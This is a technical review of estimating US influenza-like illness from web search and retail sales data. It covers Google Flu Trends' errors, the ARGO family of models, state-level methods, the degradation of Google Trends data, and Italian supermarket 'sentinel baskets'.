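A new H1N1 influenza virus spread through the United States in the spring of 2009, when influenza-like illness normally declines. The official national figure reached 2.7 percent at the end of April. Google's estimates peaked at 1.5 percent, and from May to August they stayed below the level expected without an epidemic. In the Mid-Atlantic region, which had a much larger spring wave, the official peak was 4.9 percent and Google's was 1.4 percent.

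*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), a study by Google and CDC staff, reported a correlation of only 0.29 for that wave. Olson and colleagues found an R² of 0.91, or a correlation of about 0.95, for nearly the same months. Cook and colleagues left out two weeks around the start of May, including the week of the official peak, because of the enormous news coverage, and this probably explains the difference. Neither correlation measures how far the estimates were too low. Olson and colleagues found that Google's total for illness above the seasonal baseline was about 3 percent of the official one.

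Queries about complications, such as bronchitis and pneumonia, and their symptoms made up 48 percent of the original model's search volume. Cook and colleagues found that searches for "symptoms of flu", "symptoms of bronchitis" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had all followed ILI closely before the pandemic. During the pandemic, "symptoms of flu" still followed ILI, but the other two were too low to match it, especially in the autumn wave. One plausible reason is that bronchitis and pneumonia searches had tracked winter chest infections in general, not only influenza. Cook and colleagues also suggest that people may search differently when they fall ill in summer, and that more people with mild illness may have gone to a doctor in the first weeks, which would raise the official figure without a matching rise in searches.

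Google replaced the model on 24 September 2009. The new model used about 160 queries instead of about 40, and only 11 queries were in both. The word "flu" appeared in 72 percent of its queries, up from 14 percent. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the official figures for the spring wave, but the team had used that wave to build the model. The autumn wave was a better test because most of it came after the launch. For that wave, the correlation was 0.985 and the typical error (RMSE) was 0.7 percentage points, compared with 2.3 for the old model.

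Local results were worse. In New York City, the revised model put the peak of the autumn wave three weeks earlier than the city's emergency department data did. The departments already reported daily to the city with a delay of about a day, so the search data wasn't faster there.

### The overestimate of 2012–13

The revised model erred in the opposite direction three years later. Google's own account, *Google Disease Trends* (Copeland, Romano and colleagues, 2013), gives the figures for the worst weeks and the estimates two alternative models would have produced.

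| Week starting | Official ILI (%) | Google Flu Trends (%) | Same method, retrained on 2003–2012 (%) | Elastic Net (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 December 2012 | 6.07 | 7.90 | 6.17 | 5.26 |
| 30 December | 4.65 | 8.62 | 6.38 | 5.15 |
| 6 January 2013 | 4.33 | 10.11 | 7.62 | 6.20 |
| 13 January | 4.52 | 10.56 | 8.21 | 5.82 |
| 20 January | 4.22 | 9.41 | 7.44 | 5.39 |

In the week of 13 January, Google's estimate was more than twice the official figure. Official ILI fell after Christmas, but Google's estimates kept rising for another three weeks. For the last three weeks in the table, Google's average error was 5.7 percentage points, whereas repeating the official value from two weeks earlier would have given an average error of 0.7.

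Elastic Net is a form of regression that gives each query its own weight and shrinks the weights of unhelpful queries towards zero. It would have reduced the average error in those three weeks to about 1.4 points, still twice the error from repeating the official value. Google tried it after that season's estimates had gone wrong, which is an easier test than running it live.

Olson and colleagues compared ten seasons of Google's estimates with official data at three geographic scales. To compare size, they divided the excess illness (illness above the seasonal baseline) in Google's estimates by the excess illness in the official data. A ratio of 1 would mean the two were equal.

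| Outbreak | Place | Official peak (%) | Google's peak (%) | Ratio of excess illness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spring 2009, original model | United States | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.03 |
| | Mid-Atlantic | 4.9 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| | New York City | 14.3 | 1.4 | 0.02 |
| 2012–13, revised model | United States | 6.1 | 10.6 | 2.68 |
| | Mid-Atlantic | 5.7 | 13.0 | 2.08 |
| | New York City | 5.9 | 12.7 | 2.96 |

The New York City comparison for 2009 is rough because Google's estimate covers the whole state, while the emergency visits are only the city's. The national figures don't have this problem.

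Even in 2012–13, the national R² was 0.90. Estimates that are always double the true values correlate perfectly with them, so the validation correlation of 0.97 was little evidence that the estimates would be the right size. Correlation also fell when the models ran on new data. The original model's national R² was 0.91 in the years used to build it and 0.64 afterwards, and the revised model's fell from 0.94 to 0.73.

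Copeland and colleagues wrote that they cared mainly about the start and peak of a season, and that the number of cases was usually secondary. Google Flu Trends also failed by that standard in 2012–13. Olson and colleagues found that its national estimates crossed the epidemic threshold eight weeks before the official data did and peaked three weeks after them.

### What older official figures could do

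*The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) compared Google Flu Trends with a simple model based on the time of year and official figures that were already public, usually about two weeks old. The simple model's mean absolute error was 0.311 percentage points, against 0.486 for Google Flu Trends. Even three-week-old official data gave a better estimate of current influenza than Google Flu Trends did.

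They also showed that Google's estimates were already too high before the season that made headlines. The estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011, and in 2011–12 they overshot by more than half. That season was mild, so the errors looked small in percentage points. If the estimate was too high one week, it was usually too high the next, and the size of the error varied with the season. Anyone who compared each new official figure with Google's earlier estimate could therefore have corrected part of the error.

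Katsikopoulos and colleagues later made an even simpler comparison, between Google Flu Trends and a persistence baseline, for March 2007 to August 2015. The mean absolute error was 0.38 percentage points for Google Flu Trends and 0.20 for the baseline.

Searches did worse than official data when used alone, but they improved estimates when combined with it. When Lazer and colleagues added Google's estimates, and the recent errors in those estimates, to the model of past official figures, the error fell from 0.311 to 0.232.

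### Competing explanations

*The Parable of Google Flu* attributes the failures partly to chance correlations. With 50 million candidate queries and only 1,152 data points, some queries were bound to match past influenza without being related to it. The data points also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because they came from the same four winters in nine neighbouring or similar regions. The paper calls the original model "part flu detector, part winter detector", which fits its failure in a spring epidemic.

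One detail of that argument is doubtful. Lazer and colleagues say Google's team removed odd seasonal search terms, such as those about basketball, by an ad hoc method, but Ginsberg and colleagues report no such step. Basketball was excluded because it ranked below the top 45 queries, the number that gave the best fit on weeks left out of the fitting. Still, it is worrying that the method ranked basketball and the Oscars among the 100 best indicators of influenza out of 50 million queries.

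Chance correlations explain the errors of 2009 better than those of 2012–13, because the revised model's queries were much more directly about influenza. Lazer and colleagues suspect that changes to Google's search engine caused the later errors. In June 2011 Google reported that it had begun suggesting related searches, which could lead someone looking up influenza to search for treatments as well. In February 2012 it reported that searches for symptoms such as "fever" and "cough" now returned possible diagnoses. Either change could increase the number of flu searches per ill person, which would raise the model's estimate of illness.

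The timing fits, since the long run of overestimates began in August 2011. Lazer and colleagues also found that searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell a cold from flu, correlated closely with Google's errors. But they had only national data from a public tool, and Google had never released the queries its model used, so nobody outside the company could check whether those queries had jumped when the search page changed.

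Copeland and colleagues at Google found that several flu-related queries had surged for much of the 2012–13 season and concluded that media reports were responsible. The model had a filter for sudden spikes, but its designers expected news-driven spikes to last three to seven days, so the longer surge got through. News coverage can increase searches for a query, as happened immediately after the *New York Times* printed one of the model's queries in 2008. Google kept the list of queries secret to avoid this effect.

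In *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, their follow-up on the 2013–14 season, Lazer and colleagues argue that heavy news coverage in 2012–13 can't explain the large proportional errors of 2011–12. They add that the revised model did fairly well during the bird flu scare of 2005–06 and the swine flu scare of 2009, when coverage was probably at least as intense. Google's chart of news volume against error seems to include news only from 2010, so it leaves out both scares.

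The second objection is weaker than it looks, because Google built the revised model on data that included the bird flu scare and the first months of the pandemic. Queries that surged with those headlines would have scored badly and probably been left out. Only autumn 2009 really tested the model under heavy news coverage. Its estimates held up, but influenza was also very common that autumn, so a model driven by searches from worried people who weren't ill could have looked accurate too.

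According to Google's table, retraining the model on data up to 2012 would have cut the error in the worst week from 6.0 to 3.7 percentage points, which suggests that roughly two fifths of that error came from the model being out of date. The rest might have come from news coverage, or from changes in the search engine that retraining didn't correct because only one or two of the nine seasons of data were recent.

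Google Flu Trends persistently overestimated influenza from 2011, and lagged official data gave better results. These findings are well established, but the causes of the overestimates are not. News coverage and search-engine changes are both plausible causes and may have acted together. Separating their effects would require weekly counts for each query in the model.

### Repairs and closure

Copeland and colleagues said that for the 2013–14 season Google would adopt Elastic Net and use a measure of news coverage to reduce the influence of affected queries. A year later, however, Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, described the 2013–14 model as retrained but "still using the original method". Google's accounts of how often it retrained the model also differ. Cook and colleagues promised annual updates in 2011, Copeland and colleagues said in 2013 that there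 had been none since 2009, and Stefansen said in 2014 that Google retrained the model once a year.

The published data were confusing too. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's results for earlier years contained the 2008 model's results. For 6 October 2013, Google's main page gave an estimate of 1.405 percent, while a file supposedly from the same model gave 0.328 percent.

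The new estimates were better. Their mean absolute error over 30 weeks was 0.211 percentage points, slightly below the 0.233 of a model using past official figures and the time of year, though the difference could easily be due to chance. They were still too high in 23 of 31 weeks, and their peak for the season was about 30 percent too high. Lazer and colleagues also warned that if Google discounts searches whenever news coverage is heavy, it may underestimate a severe epidemic that deserves the coverage.

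Santillana (2014) proposed updating the model much more often, by reselecting the queries and refitting the model every week as new official figures arrive. For 2014–15, Google itself switched to a model that used CDC data during the season, which ended its attempt to estimate US influenza from searches alone.

The public estimates stopped on 9 August 2015. Google said in *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) that it would send its search data to Columbia University, Boston Children's Hospital and CDC so that they could build their own models. It told MobiHealthNews that the closure did not reflect a loss of confidence in the data's accuracy. Google had maintained throughout that the system was meant to complement official surveillance, as the 2009 paper says. But an estimate that is less accurate than a two-week-old official figure adds little to official surveillance unless someone combines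 the two.

### Using a pandemic to choose the queries

Google's engineers treated surges of public worry as noise to filter out. *Learning from pandemics* (Mesquita, Loureiro and colleagues, 2026) instead uses them to sort queries by whether illness or worry prompted the search. This may be possible because illness and worry both surge in a pandemic, but not always in the same weeks.

They started with 42 influenza-related search terms, chosen from earlier studies, their own suggestions and Google's related searches. For each, they took weekly US search volumes from March 2009 to August 2010. They then used hierarchical clustering, which starts with every term in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups whose curves are most alike. No case counts entered this step. It produced three clusters:

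- Nine terms, including "flu symptoms" and "flu treatment", had a sharp peak in early 2009 and a broader rise later. Of the three clusters, this one had the highest correlation with confirmed cases.
- A second group peaked once in early 2009 and then faded. It followed mentions of influenza on television and in the *New York Times* more closely.
- The remaining terms, among them "fever" and "sore throat", were noisier and peaked in late 2009.

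The researchers then tested whether terms sorted in the pandemic could estimate ordinary influenza afterwards. They fitted linear regressions to weekly influenza case counts from laboratory surveillance. Each regression used data from August 2010 to one of the six summers from 2013 to 2018, and they tested it on later seasons. Their R² is stricter than the one Olson and colleagues used, because it also falls when estimates are the wrong size. It is 1 for a perfect estimate and can be negative for a very bad one.

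The model with only the nine terms had an R² between 0.90 and 0.97. It beat the model with all 42 terms in four of the six tests, tied in one and lost in the most recent. Having fewer terms explains only part of the gain. For each test, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of nine terms, which had average R² values of 0.56 to 0.81. The nine chosen terms beat more than 90 percent of the random sets in five tests, but only about 60 percent in the last.

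The nine-term cluster's advantage over ordinary statistical selection is mostly stability. Lasso, a close relative of Elastic Net, was about as accurate but picked different terms in different seasons. Choosing the terms most correlated with cases sometimes beat the cluster, but the number needed ranged from 34 in one season to a single term, "influenza a", in others. A fixed list is easier to explain and monitor, but it can go out of date, and the weak result in the last test may be an early sign of that.

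The method did less well for COVID-19, where the researchers used 68 search terms and added past case counts to the regression. The best cluster again beat the full list, but by a smaller margin. Across 142 overlapping test periods, R² was above 0.6 in some and near zero or negative in others. Searches for "loss of smell" became less useful after early 2022, once the Omicron variant had spread and symptoms and testing habits had changed.

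For influenza, the study shows that a pandemic can help pick search terms for the ordinary seasons after it. It doesn't show that those terms would track the next influenza pandemic, since the clusters came from the 2009 pandemic and all the tests covered later periods. The influenza tests also omit the comparison that Google Flu Trends failed, against a persistence baseline or a model of past case counts, so repeating last week's count might have scored nearly as well.

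## Searches combined with past official reports

Google Flu Trends did worse than official figures that were already two weeks old, but adding its estimates to a model based on past figures improved that model. From 2014 onward, several groups built on this combination. Past reports show roughly how much influenza there was a week or two ago, and searches give some indication of what has changed since.

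### Adding Google Flu Trends to a model of past ILI

Preis and Moat (2014), in *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches*, ran the same kind of model with and without search data. They estimated the national percentage of visits for ILI in each of 194 weeks, from January 2010 to September 2013. Each estimate was for the week just ending and used official figures up to the week before (k = 1, h = 0). Official figures were sometimes older, but the short delay made the test stricter because searches can add less when official reports are more recent.

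Preis and Moat's baseline was an ARIMA model, an autoregressive model that can also use its own recent errors. An automatic procedure selected three past ILI values and two past errors. The second model added the Google Flu Trends estimate for the target week. When they fitted both models to all 194 weeks at once, adding the search data cut the mean absolute error by 14.4 percent. This result is in-sample, because each model was fitted to the same weeks it then estimated.

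For an out-of-sample test, they refitted both models every week, using only the preceding 4, 8, 16 or 32 weeks. Adding Google search data cut the error by 16.0 percent with the 32-week window, 21.3 percent with 16 weeks and 52.7 percent with four. The four-week reduction was so large mainly because the baseline did poorly with so little data. Its median error with four weeks was 0.137 percentage points, compared with about 0.095 for the longer windows. The error of the model with searches varied much less, between 0.067 and 0.082.

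Both models used revised ILI figures, which Preis and Moat downloaded in December 2013, and not data as first published.

### The ARGO model

Google Flu Trends reduced all its queries to one number, so a model that used it could only trust the whole bundle more or less. Yang, Santillana and Kou (2015), in *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*, gave each query its own coefficient. The name stands for "AutoRegression with GOogle search data", and the model is

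yₜ = μ + α₁yₜ₋₁ + … + α₅₂yₜ₋₅₂ + β₁X₁,ₜ + … + β₁₀₀X₁₀₀,ₜ + εₜ

- yₜ is the logit of the share of doctor visits that are for ILI in week t, and yₜ₋₁ to yₜ₋₅₂ are the same quantity in the 52 weeks before.
- Xᵢ,ₜ is the natural logarithm of the search volume for query i in week t, after adding 0.5.
- μ is a constant, the α's are the coefficients of past ILI, and the β's are the coefficients of the queries.
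- εₜ is the error, which the model assumes to be normally distributed with a constant spread.

Google Flu Trends also used the logit transformation. The logarithm suits search volumes because they tend to grow exponentially as a peak approaches. Google reports volumes as whole numbers from 0 to 100, so adding 0.5 avoids taking the logarithm of zero.

The equation for week t includes searches from that week but ILI only up to week t − 1, so the model always estimates the first week without an official figure. Because it needs a full week of searches, its estimate is a nowcast if run on the Saturday the week ends and a hindcast if run on Sunday or later.

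ARGO has 153 unknown numbers (the constant, 52 α's and 100 β's) and only 104 weeks of data to fit them. Ordinary regression has no unique answer in that situation. Yang and colleagues instead chose the values that minimise

Σ (yₜ − fitted value)² + λ × (Σ|αⱼ| + Σ|βᵢ|)

The first sum runs over the 104 weeks. The second part is the Lasso penalty on the size of the coefficients. A query keeps a nonzero coefficient only if it reduces the squared errors by more than its coefficient adds to the penalty. The value of λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the researchers chose it by cross-validation, fitting the model on part of the window and checking it on the rest. On average, 14 of the 100 queries had nonzero coefficients in a given week.

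A penalty on squared coefficients shrinks weak terms without removing them, because the square of a small coefficient is tiny. Yang and colleagues tried this penalty on data from 2007 to early 2009, before their test period. The model's RMSE was 17 percent above the persistence baseline's with this penalty and 36 percent below it with the Lasso penalty.

Every week, the 104-week window moves forward one week and the model is refitted. A shorter window would adapt faster to new search habits but contain too few winters, while a longer one would give weight to habits people no longer have.

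Each of these choices addresses a weakness of Google Flu Trends. ARGO is refitted every week, whereas Google Flu Trends went years without an update. Separate coefficients let one query lose influence when its meaning changes, without reducing the influence of the others. Past ILI ties the estimate to a recent measurement, and the longer lags add information about the season. The penalty reduces the influence of at least some queries that match flu only by chance. Yang and colleagues took their queries from Google Correlate, a public tool that listed the searches most correlated with a given series, and the list for March 2009 included "basketball standings", "march vacation" and "virginia wrestling". ARGO often gave such terms a coefficient of zero.

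The equation assumes that searches in a given week depend only on that week's ILI, which looks doubtful. Under this assumption, searching that is unusually heavy for the level of ILI one week would be unrelated to unusually heavy searching the week before. But the errors of Google Flu Trends came in long runs, which suggests that the two are related. ARGO can correct for such a run only by refitting after official figures show it.

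### One weekly update

This invented update uses one past ILI value and three queries. On Friday, CDC published 3.0 percent for last week. It is now Saturday evening, and this week's figure is six days away. On Google's scale, searches for "flu symptoms" have risen from 40 to 60 and searches for "fever reducer" from 30 to 36. The table shows what each term contributes, and what it would have contributed if searches had stayed at last week's level.

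| Term | Coefficient | With last week's searches | With this week's searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | | −2.150 | −2.150 |
| Last week's ILI, logit(0.030) = −3.476 | 0.8 | −2.781 | −2.781 |
| "flu symptoms", ln(40.5) or ln(60.5) | 0.3 | 1.110 | 1.231 |
| "fever reducer", ln(30.5) or ln(36.5) | 0.1 | 0.342 | 0.360 |
| "basketball standings" | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sum | | −3.479 | −3.340 |
| Estimated ILI | | 3.0% | 3.4% |

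The jump in searches raises estimated ILI from 3.0 to 3.4 percent, mostly because of the query "flu symptoms". A 50 percent rise in the main query raises the estimate by only about a seventh because the estimate also depends on last week's official figure.

Suppose a news story sent healthy people to Google, pushing the estimate up to 3.4 percent, and the figure CDC publishes on Friday is 3.0 percent. The next estimate then starts from the official 3.0, and the error enters the training window, where it will usually lower the coefficient of "flu symptoms" a little.

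### How accurate ARGO was

Yang and colleagues tested ARGO on the weeks from the end of March 2009 to July 2015. They ran the test first with revised ILI figures and then with the figures as first published, scoring both against the final values. The table gives each model's RMSE in the second test, divided by that of the persistence baseline.

| Model | Whole period | 2009 pandemic | 2012–13 | 2013–14 | 2014–15 |
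|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Google Flu Trends | 2.00 | 0.70 | 4.39 | 0.89 | 0.71 |
| Santillana's search model, refitted weekly | 0.90 | 0.86 | 1.25 | 0.37 | 0.69 |
| Three past ILI values | 0.96 | 0.81 | 1.09 | 0.95 | 0.93 |
| Three past ILI values and Google Flu Trends | 0.83 | 0.53 | 1.17 | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Persistence, RMSE in percentage points | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.46 |

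The two rows with three past ILI values compare a simple model with and without Google Flu Trends, similar to Preis and Moat's test. Adding Google Flu Trends improved the model over the whole period but made it worse in 2012–13 and 2013–14. It helped most during the 2009 pandemic, but Google had used some data from that pandemic to build it.

The paper reports that ARGO's mean absolute error rose only from about 0.13 to 0.14 percentage points when the researchers repeated the test with data as first published. The error rose from 0.20 to 0.25 for the persistence baseline and from 0.19 to 0.25 for the model with three past values, so the test on revised data had understated how much ARGO improved on them. The repeat did not fully reproduce real-time conditions, because the researchers used the final version of off-season figures when CDC had no archived one.

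ARGO still failed at some of the times when accurate estimates were most needed. It underestimated ILI at the start of the 2009 pandemic, in the week ending 2 May, because the past ILI terms pulled its estimate towards normal spring levels. In 2012–13 its estimate of the peak was off by one week, compared with two weeks for Santillana's model and about four for Google Flu Trends.

Searches cannot be credited with ARGO's whole gain over the simple autoregressive model, because ARGO also used 52 past ILI values and that model used only three. The result also depends on which download of the search data is used. Yang and colleagues collected the same queries from Google Trends, Google's public search-volume site, on 25 days in April 2015 and reran ARGO for part of the 2014–15 season with each download. The RMSE averaged 0.226 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 0.013 across downloads.

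*Incorporating connectivity among Internet search data for enhanced influenza-like illness tracking* (Ning, Hussain and Wang, 2024) reran ARGO as a benchmark, and its results differed far more. It used 161 queries and topics and a newer source of search volumes. Both studies used revised ILI as the target for the results below, and their persistence errors are almost identical, so the target can't explain the difference in results.

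| Season | Persistence RMSE | ARGO, 2015 paper | ARGO, 2024 rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| 2011–12 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| 2012–13 | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| 2013–14 | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.18 |
| 2014–15 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 0.24 |

In four of the five seasons, the rerun's error was at least a fifth higher, and in 2010–11 ARGO's advantage over repeating last week's figure disappeared. Across 2009–2020, ARGO's RMSE in the rerun was 26 percent below the baseline's, which is still a clear improvement but much smaller than the gain in the original table.

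Ning and colleagues' own model, ARGO-C, groups queries whose volumes move together, such as "treat flu" and "how to treat the flu", then adds a penalty that can remove a whole group at once. It lowered the national RMSE from 0.261 to 0.246 percentage points and barely changed the mean absolute error. The estimated improvement in RMSE was 7 percent with a standard error of 5. This is weak evidence that grouping helps nationally.

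### From the nation to the states

Health departments mostly act within one state, where search data are much poorer. Google Trends uses a random sample of searches, so a count of 10,000 searches for a phrase nationwide would vary by about 1 percent by chance, while a count of 25 in a small state would vary by about 20 percent. To protect privacy, Google also reports zero when a phrase is too rare in a place. State ILI figures are noisier as well, because they come from fewer clinics.

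Lu, Hattab and colleagues (2019), in *Improved state-level influenza nowcasting in the United States leveraging Internet-based data*, fitted a separate ARGO model to each of 37 states. They added weekly visit counts from athenahealth, a company that runs electronic health records for doctors. They compared ARGO with an autoregressive model that used 52 past ILI values and the same type of penalty, which made it a stronger baseline than the one in the national study. Across 111 combinations of state and season, ARGO had the lower RMSE in 83 but the lower percentage error in only 47. The researchers concluded that ARGO did better than the baseline when there was a lot of influenza and worse when there was little.

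A second model, Net, estimates a state's ILI from its own past and from ILI in the other 36 states. This week's official figures for those states are missing too, so Net uses their ARGO estimates instead. Net beat ARGO in about half the states. The final system, ARGONet, uses whichever model did better over the last one to three weeks. From 2014 to 2017, it had a lower RMSE than ARGO in 29 of the 37 states.

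*Use Internet Search Data to Accurately Track State-Level Influenza Epidemics* (Yang, Ning and Kou, 2022) describes a model called ARGOX that pools the information more systematically. It covers 49 states (Florida published no ILI data), Washington DC and New York City. For most of these places, ARGOX first combines two thirds of each query's local volume with one third of its regional volume, which fills in many of the zeros in the local data. A penalised regression turns the combined volumes into a first estimate for the state. ARGO supplies a national estimate, and a similar model supplies a regional one.

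The second step estimates how far ILI has moved since last week's official figure. It takes a weighted sum of four numbers: the previous week's change, and the gaps between last week's figure and each of the state, regional and national estimates. Suppose a state's last figure was 3.0 percent, after a rise of 0.1 points, and the estimates from searches are 3.8 percent for the state, 3.4 for the region and 3.3 for the nation. With weights of 0.2, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.3, the estimated change is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.31 points, so the new estimate is 3.3 percent. The weights come from the past two years of data, and noisy state searches generally get a small one.

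For 44 of the 51 places, the model also uses predictors from all the other places, so a rise in Oregon can raise the estimate for California. This gives 176 predictors and only 104 weeks of data to estimate their weights. To keep this manageable, the researchers assumed that the errors of the state, regional and national estimates are independent. That is hardly realistic, since all three estimates rely on Google searches and a national news story could push them up together. Hawaii, Alaska, Vermont, Montana, North Dakota, Maine and South Dakota get a simpler model without the other states, because they are remote or their influenza follows a different pattern.

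From October 2014 to March 2020, ARGOX's mean squared error was 28 percent below that of the persistence baseline, averaged over the 51 places. Its RMSE, which is in percentage points and easier to interpret, was about 15 percent lower. ARGOX beat persistence in all 51 places, which no other method in the comparison did. For the 37 states and three seasons that Lu and colleagues had covered, ARGOX's mean squared error was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for ARGONet.

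Neither state study used data as first published. CDC began releasing state ILI figures only in 2017, and only for some states, so nobody could have run these models in real time for the earlier seasons. If state figures change more after publication than national ones, real-time errors would have been larger for both the baselines and the search models.

### Beyond the current week

ARGO can forecast further ahead with only one change, which is to pair this week's data in the regression with ILI one, two or three weeks later. In *Using electronic health records and Internet search information for accurate influenza forecasting* (2017), Yang, Santillana and colleagues did this for the whole country, using 129 queries, athenahealth's visit counts and ILI data as first published. They fixed all the model's settings before looking at the second of the two test periods below. The percentages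 compare ARGO's RMSE with that of an autoregressive model using four past ILI values.

| Target | RMSE, July 2013–February 2015 (points) | Reduction | RMSE, February 2015–July 2016 (points) | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Week just ending | 0.12 | 67% | 0.07 | 62% |
| 1 week later | 0.27 | 54% | 0.18 | 41% |
| 2 weeks later | 0.37 | 48% | 0.27 | 28% |
| 3 weeks later | 0.40 | 49% | 0.39 | 10% |

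The error more than doubled between the week just ending and the week after it. In the second period, the advantage over the autoregressive model also shrank steadily as the forecasts reached further ahead, and little remained at three weeks. By mean absolute error, the three-week advantage was larger, at 27 percent. The dating of the estimates also slightly overstates how far ahead they reached. The authors date each estimate to Saturday, but athenahealth's counts for a week arrived on the following Monday. By then the estimate for the "week just ending" was a hindcast, and the longest forecast reached two weeks ahead instead of three.

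The share of this gain that came from searches is unknown. Visit counts for the target week are almost an early version of the official figure, rather than a proxy signal.

Two studies of COVID-19 show why searches become less useful at longer forecast horizons. Both shifted each query by the number of weeks that best aligned it with the later outcome. *COVID-19 forecasts using Internet search information in the United States* predicted deaths, which follow the first symptoms by weeks. A model using both searches and past data beat simplified versions of itself at one to four weeks ahead. A model using only searches barely beat persistence on mean absolute error and did worse on RMSE. *Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* found much shorter lags for COVID-19 cases. Beyond two weeks ahead, most lags were shorter than the forecast horizon, so the informative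 searches had not happened yet. An earlier search-based model did worse than persistence at three weeks.

Doctor visits for ILI are probably more like cases than deaths in this respect, since people tend to search for a fever and see a doctor within the same few days. If so, a search-based model can forecast better mainly because it starts from a better estimate of the present.

Some researchers have tried to forecast much further ahead. In *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, Dang, Mo and colleagues (2026) compared neural networks and other models, and named internet searches and the strictness of pandemic restrictions as critical predictors. Their best model projected that ILI would decline to its baseline over 26 weeks. Searches made at the start can hardly provide much information about influenza half a year later, and ILI usually returns to baseline after a season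 anyway.

### Search data after 2020

All these models depend on a steady supply of search data, which has become worse. Google closed Google Correlate in December 2019. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, repeatedly downloaded volumes for the same 161 queries in 52 places. The share of values that were zeros rose from 64 percent on 11 February 2024 to 84 percent two weeks later and 87 percent by late April. They suspect that Google changed its algorithm.

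To fix this, they first group rare queries that move together and ask Google for the combined volume, which is more likely to exceed the privacy threshold. In Tennessee, the data for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were 96, 63 and 86 percent zeros when requested separately, but only 40 percent when requested together. They then smooth the noisier series, using only past values, and remove long-term trends.

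To test the result, they estimated weekly influenza admissions from October 2022 to April 2024 using an ARIMA model with and without search data. They call the estimates "1-week-ahead", but the model uses searches from the target week, so these are nowcasts. Adding raw search data raised the mean squared error by 54 percent nationally and 22 percent in the states. Adding cleaned data lowered it by 58 and 24 percent, or about 35 and 13 percent in RMSE. Grouping the queries accounted for most of the national gain.

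The national result is based on 80 weeks, and two significance tests gave conflicting results on whether it was more than chance. The damage from raw data may also be specific to this design, because the model could include up to 35 queries with no penalty on their coefficients. It therefore had little protection against the kind of noise that ARGO's penalty is meant to remove.

Cleaning search data can't make up for people no longer searching. Xu, Du and Gardner (2026) compared US states in *Rising LLM Use Undermines Search-Based Indicators of Respiratory Hospitalizations*. They found that as the use of large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots, increased, Google symptom searches became less useful for predicting later respiratory admissions. This may be because people now describe their symptoms to chatbots instead. However, chatbots spread in the same years that Google Trends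 data deteriorated, and the association can't show how much each contributed to the decline.

Forecasters also lost a convenient source when Delphi's daily feed of symptom searches, which went down to individual counties, stopped updating after 16 November 2025, according to the group's *Google Symptoms*.

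## Supermarket and pharmacy sales

Sales data record what people bought and don't depend on how a search engine works. Their weakness is that people buy groceries for many reasons besides illness. In the most detailed attempt to find influenza in supermarket sales, Miliou and colleagues used receipts from COOP, a large Italian supermarket chain, to estimate national ILI. Other researchers have used sales of medicines, which are more obviously linked to illness.

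### From receipts to product groups

The Italian data cover about 30 million shopping sessions in Livorno province from 2010 to 2015. About 150,000 customers used loyalty cards, so the researchers could follow a household's purchases across receipts. They grouped the chain's 571,092 items into 2,665 product types by ignoring brands and package sizes.

For each influenza season, they chose products using only the season before. For 2014–15, the steps were:

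1. Add up the weekly sales of each product type in 2013–14 and correlate them with national ILI. Keep every product with a correlation above 0.2.
2. Find the week when ILI peaked and take the period from two weeks before it to two weeks after it. List every customer who bought at least one of the kept products in that period.
3. Collect all of those customers' receipts from the same weeks and find groups of products that often appear on one receipt.
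4. Add up the 2013–14 weekly sales of the products in each common group, correlate the totals with ILI, and keep the five groups with the highest correlations. The paper calls these "sentinel baskets".
5. In 2014–15, add up the weekly sales of the same products and use the totals as predictors.

In step 3, the researchers used a standard method, the Apriori algorithm, to avoid checking all of the roughly 3 billion possible groups of three among 2,665 products. A group of three can't be more common than any pair within it, because every receipt with tea, rice and oranges also has tea and rice. The algorithm therefore finds the common single products, builds pairs only from those, builds groups of three only from common pairs, and continues until no larger group is common enough.

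The method uses data on individual customers only to choose the products. In the new season, the predictor is the total sales of those products, regardless of who buys them or whether they buy them together.

Miliou and colleagues used groups of products because many individual products sell well in winter without any connection to influenza. Customers who bought influenza-tracking products around the peak were more likely to be ill or to live with someone who was, so the products they bought together should reflect illness better than any one product does. Combining the products' sales also gives a less noisy series. The researchers learned the groups from a single season because the range of products in the shops keeps changing.

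Steps 1 and 2 may not single out ill households well. A correlation of 0.2 is a low threshold, and one purchase in five weeks was enough to include a customer. Judging by the paper's averages, a typical customer bought roughly 20 items in five weeks, so many healthy households probably qualified.

### The regression and how the researchers fitted it

Written out with its coefficients, the forecasting equation for horizon k is:

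Iₜ₊ₖ = α + Σ aᵢ Iₜ₋ᵢ + Σ bⱼ Sₜ₋ⱼ

- Iₜ is the logit of ILI in week t, the last week with a published figure.
- Sₜ is the total sales of one product group in week t.
- The first sum runs from i = 0 to m − 1, where m is the number of past weeks the model uses, between 2 and 6.
- The second sum runs from j = −1 to m − 1, because the sales data reach one week further than ILI.

With m = 5, the model has five ILI values and six sales values as inputs. A larger version uses all five product groups and has 35 inputs. The baseline leaves out the sales terms. Each forecast horizon has its own model.

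The researchers fitted all these models with support vector regression (SVR). Unlike ordinary regression, SVR ignores errors smaller than a set tolerance. It penalises larger errors in proportion to their size, while keeping the fitted curve as flat as possible. The setting C controls how far the curve may bend to avoid these penalties.

The type of SVR in this study also works by comparing weeks. It measures how close the current inputs are to those of each week in the training data:

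similarity = exp(−γ × squared distance between the two sets of inputs)

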